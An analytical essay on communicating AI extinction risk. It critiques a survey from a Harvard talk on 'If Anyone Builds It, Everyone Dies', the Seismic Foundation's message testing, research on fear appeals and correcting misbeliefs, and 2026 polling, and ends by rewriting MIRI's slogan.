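On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after.

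For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares asked people before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change. People chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares represented each range by its midpoint, so the next possible answer above 50 was 70. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people gave the same answer both times.

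The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Mean change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

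One more person had heard nothing at all. The groups had started with similar estimates. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people and may mean nothing, but none of the ten raised their estimate. This pattern could arise because the talk taught newcomers an argument that the experts had already taken into account, or because newcomers defer more to a confident speaker.

The survey can't separate these explanations because it measured persuasion and had no question about what Soares claims. Someone could have wrongly thought he had said that safe superintelligence is impossible in principle, raised their estimate to 95 per cent, and been counted as persuaded. Someone who followed every step and found the argument weak would have looked unaffected. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but confidence after an hour's discussion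 is poor evidence of accuracy.

Soares had a stake in the outcome, since he gave the talk, co-wrote the book, wrote up the survey with Kestin, and was president of an organisation that campaigns for a halt. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and 57 per cent put the risk at 40 per cent or higher before he spoke. They rated their prior familiarity only after the talk, which might have changed their idea of how much they had known. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and add that people who have just heard a case for danger may feel pressure to report a higher risk.

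### Jobs, children and extinction

Some campaigners have concluded that explaining extinction better is a waste of effort and that they should talk about something else. The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants the public to press for responsible AI, makes the most detailed case for this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes, with three on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and extinction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling.

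Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second, and extinction last. The abstract calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but this overstates the result, because extinction ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages, but it can't show how many people any message would persuade. A respondent might be willing to sign a petition after reading any of the 18 but always prefer the ones about jobs. Messages about extinction would score badly with that person even though they worked. Someone persuaded by none of the messages would still have to pick a favourite. The study had no count of signatures and no control group that saw no message. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to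 politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a reason to doubt that the winning theme would produce the most signatures.

The test also provides little evidence about misreadings. A campaign about jobs may win support for AI rules, but it leaves people's beliefs about extinction unchanged. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that if politicians introduce independent audits, safety testing and legal liability to protect children or workers, these measures would later help against catastrophes too. They admit that politicians might stop at parental controls for chatbots.

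### Does the thought of death put people off?

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor performance of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview and self-esteem. On this account, a slogan like "everyone dies" catches people's attention but then makes them defensive, so they dismiss it.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than they suggest. In a classic 1994 experiment, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Many Labs 4 (2022) repeated the study in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and couldn't reproduce the effect, even where the theory's originators had advised on the design. Defenders of the theory replied that the effect appears if one leaves out laboratories with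 too few participants. Julia Haaf and colleagues reanalysed the data under many such choices about which data to leave out and still found evidence against the theory.

The message test doesn't support the theory either. When people in the focus groups talked about children, they repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also suggest death on a large scale. Both themes did better than extinction, so the mention of death alone can't have put people off. Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the theory "inferential" and say they have no direct evidence of it in the case of AI.

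Their second explanation, which has better support, is that people engage poorly with dangers they have never experienced and can't relate to themselves. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under a particular policy future. In two experiments, one on science funding (1,007 people) and one on the cybersecurity of satellites (894), people who wrote such a story felt closer to the risk than people who read an expert's account of it, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. This means the average story-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64 per cent of the readers did. The effect on policy attitudes was much less reliable. Compared with writing about something unrelated, writing the story had no clear effect on attitudes to science funding but a large effect on attitudes to satellite security.

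Neither experiment concerned extinction or tested participants on what the experts had claimed. A personal story could make a distorted warning feel as immediate as an accurate one. Because the story has to describe something happening, it could also easily make an outcome that a researcher called possible seem certain.

### What September 2026 did to the argument

The Seismic Foundation also argues that the public gives AI too little importance for warnings to work. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as part of other problems rather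 than as a problem in itself. They also identified two groups who care about AI and often take part in politics: well-educated AI users who fear for their own jobs, and older, better-off people who worry about society as a whole. According to the foundation's press release *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the survey found five such groups in all.

The reaction to Jacob Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's posts in September 2026 contradicts part of this argument. Their message about extinction reached 150 million views and led to proposals in Congress, so the subject can hold people's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues had written in November 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. YouGov found that by September 2026 the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity was 19 points higher than in 2023, though the share of conservatives hadn't changed.

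Voters' priorities seem to have changed less. In July, before the warnings, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem, and fewer than half a per cent gave an answer about computers or technology. Some people worried about AI may have answered "jobs" instead. In Jain's poll, about a month earlier, people could choose two issues, and 6 per cent included AI. In late October, the economy, health care and the war with Iran led the list in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported a similar result for the Pew Research Center. An AP-NORC survey also put living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026). These polls asked different questions, so they can't show how much AI's importance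 to voters changed. Gallup asks its open question every month, so its autumn figures would be the fair comparison with July.

Whether AI ranks low among public concerns also depends on the question. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. In a poll of American voters that Gizmodo reported, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other in a year. People seem to regard AI as a problem of the near future, which roughly matches the warnings.

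The foundation's ranking of themes held up better. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, 84 per cent of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and 62 per cent feared that it could escape control and endanger humanity, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). Jobs still came first, but loss of control worries enough voters that the theme is still worth raising.

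### Fear works better with something to do

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change what people do by describing a danger. *Appealing to Fear*, by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined studies of 27,372 people and found that such messages work on average. The effect was 0.29 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the effect of the personal stories on closeness. The messages worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger, and when they encouraged one-time actions. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear backfired. However, an earlier review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that strong fear combined with little sense of being able to act produced the most defensiveness, such as denying the danger or refusing to think about it.

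Most of this research is about health, where the action protects the person who takes it. A smoker can lower their own risk by quitting, but a reader of Coxon's post can't do anything that would noticeably lower their own risk from superintelligence. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes people who read the warning and, within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email. They may still have believed the warning, because giving up the chatbot would have made no difference. The actions that might help are collective, such as pressing a legislator to support a law, and each person contributes very little to them.

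Some misreadings are worse than others. Someone who hears "high risk" as "certain", or "unsolved" as "impossible", may decide that nothing can be done. If Witte and Allen are right, people who are afraid and see no remedy are the most likely to dismiss the whole subject as nonsense.

### Correcting a false belief

Psychologists once feared that corrections would make people believe a false claim more strongly. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested this in experiments with more than 10,000 people on 52 political issues and found almost no sign of it. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. So telling someone that Hubinger didn't predict certain extinction is unlikely to strengthen the misreading.

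Corrections also work less well when they remove an explanation without supplying another. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read about a warehouse fire. An early report said that a cupboard had held paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that it had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They blamed these much less when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson.

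"Researchers don't say that safe AI is impossible" is a weak correction because it leaves the listener wondering why researchers are so alarmed. A better version explains that nobody yet has a reliable way to make AI safe, and that companies may build a superintelligence before anybody finds one. "It's nothing like *The Terminator*" is also weak unless the speaker explains how a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone.

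Corrections also fade. John Carey and colleagues (2022) found that fact-checks about Covid-19 reduced false beliefs in the United States, Britain and Canada, but only temporarily. A correction may also change a belief without changing the opinion that seemed to rest on it. When Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2020) showed people a fact-check of Donald Trump's claims about crime in his 2016 convention speech, their beliefs about crime became more accurate, but they liked Trump as much as before. An accurate account of Hubinger's estimate would probably teach many readers what he said without changing how they vote.

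### One sentence, rewritten

MIRI's sentence "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies" is short, memorable and easy to misread. It leaves out the condition about today's methods, the uncertainty in MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent, and the remedy, a worldwide halt. A version that keeps all three might read:

> If companies go on to build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, we think there is more than a 90 per cent chance that everyone will die. Governments could prevent this by halting the work worldwide until researchers know how to make it safe, and you can ask your representative to support that.

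"If companies go on to build" replaces "if anyone builds" because the 90 per cent figure assumes that nobody stops them. "We think" shows that the number is a judgement. The last clause gives the reader something to do, as the research on fear recommends, although a letter to a politician is a small response to so large a danger.

The new version is nine times as long, which is too long for a headline. "Superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, researchers say" would fit, and it keeps the condition and the uncertainty but leaves out the proposed halt. Most AI researchers would still think 90 per cent far too high, and many would reject the halt, but they would be disagreeing with MIRI's actual position.
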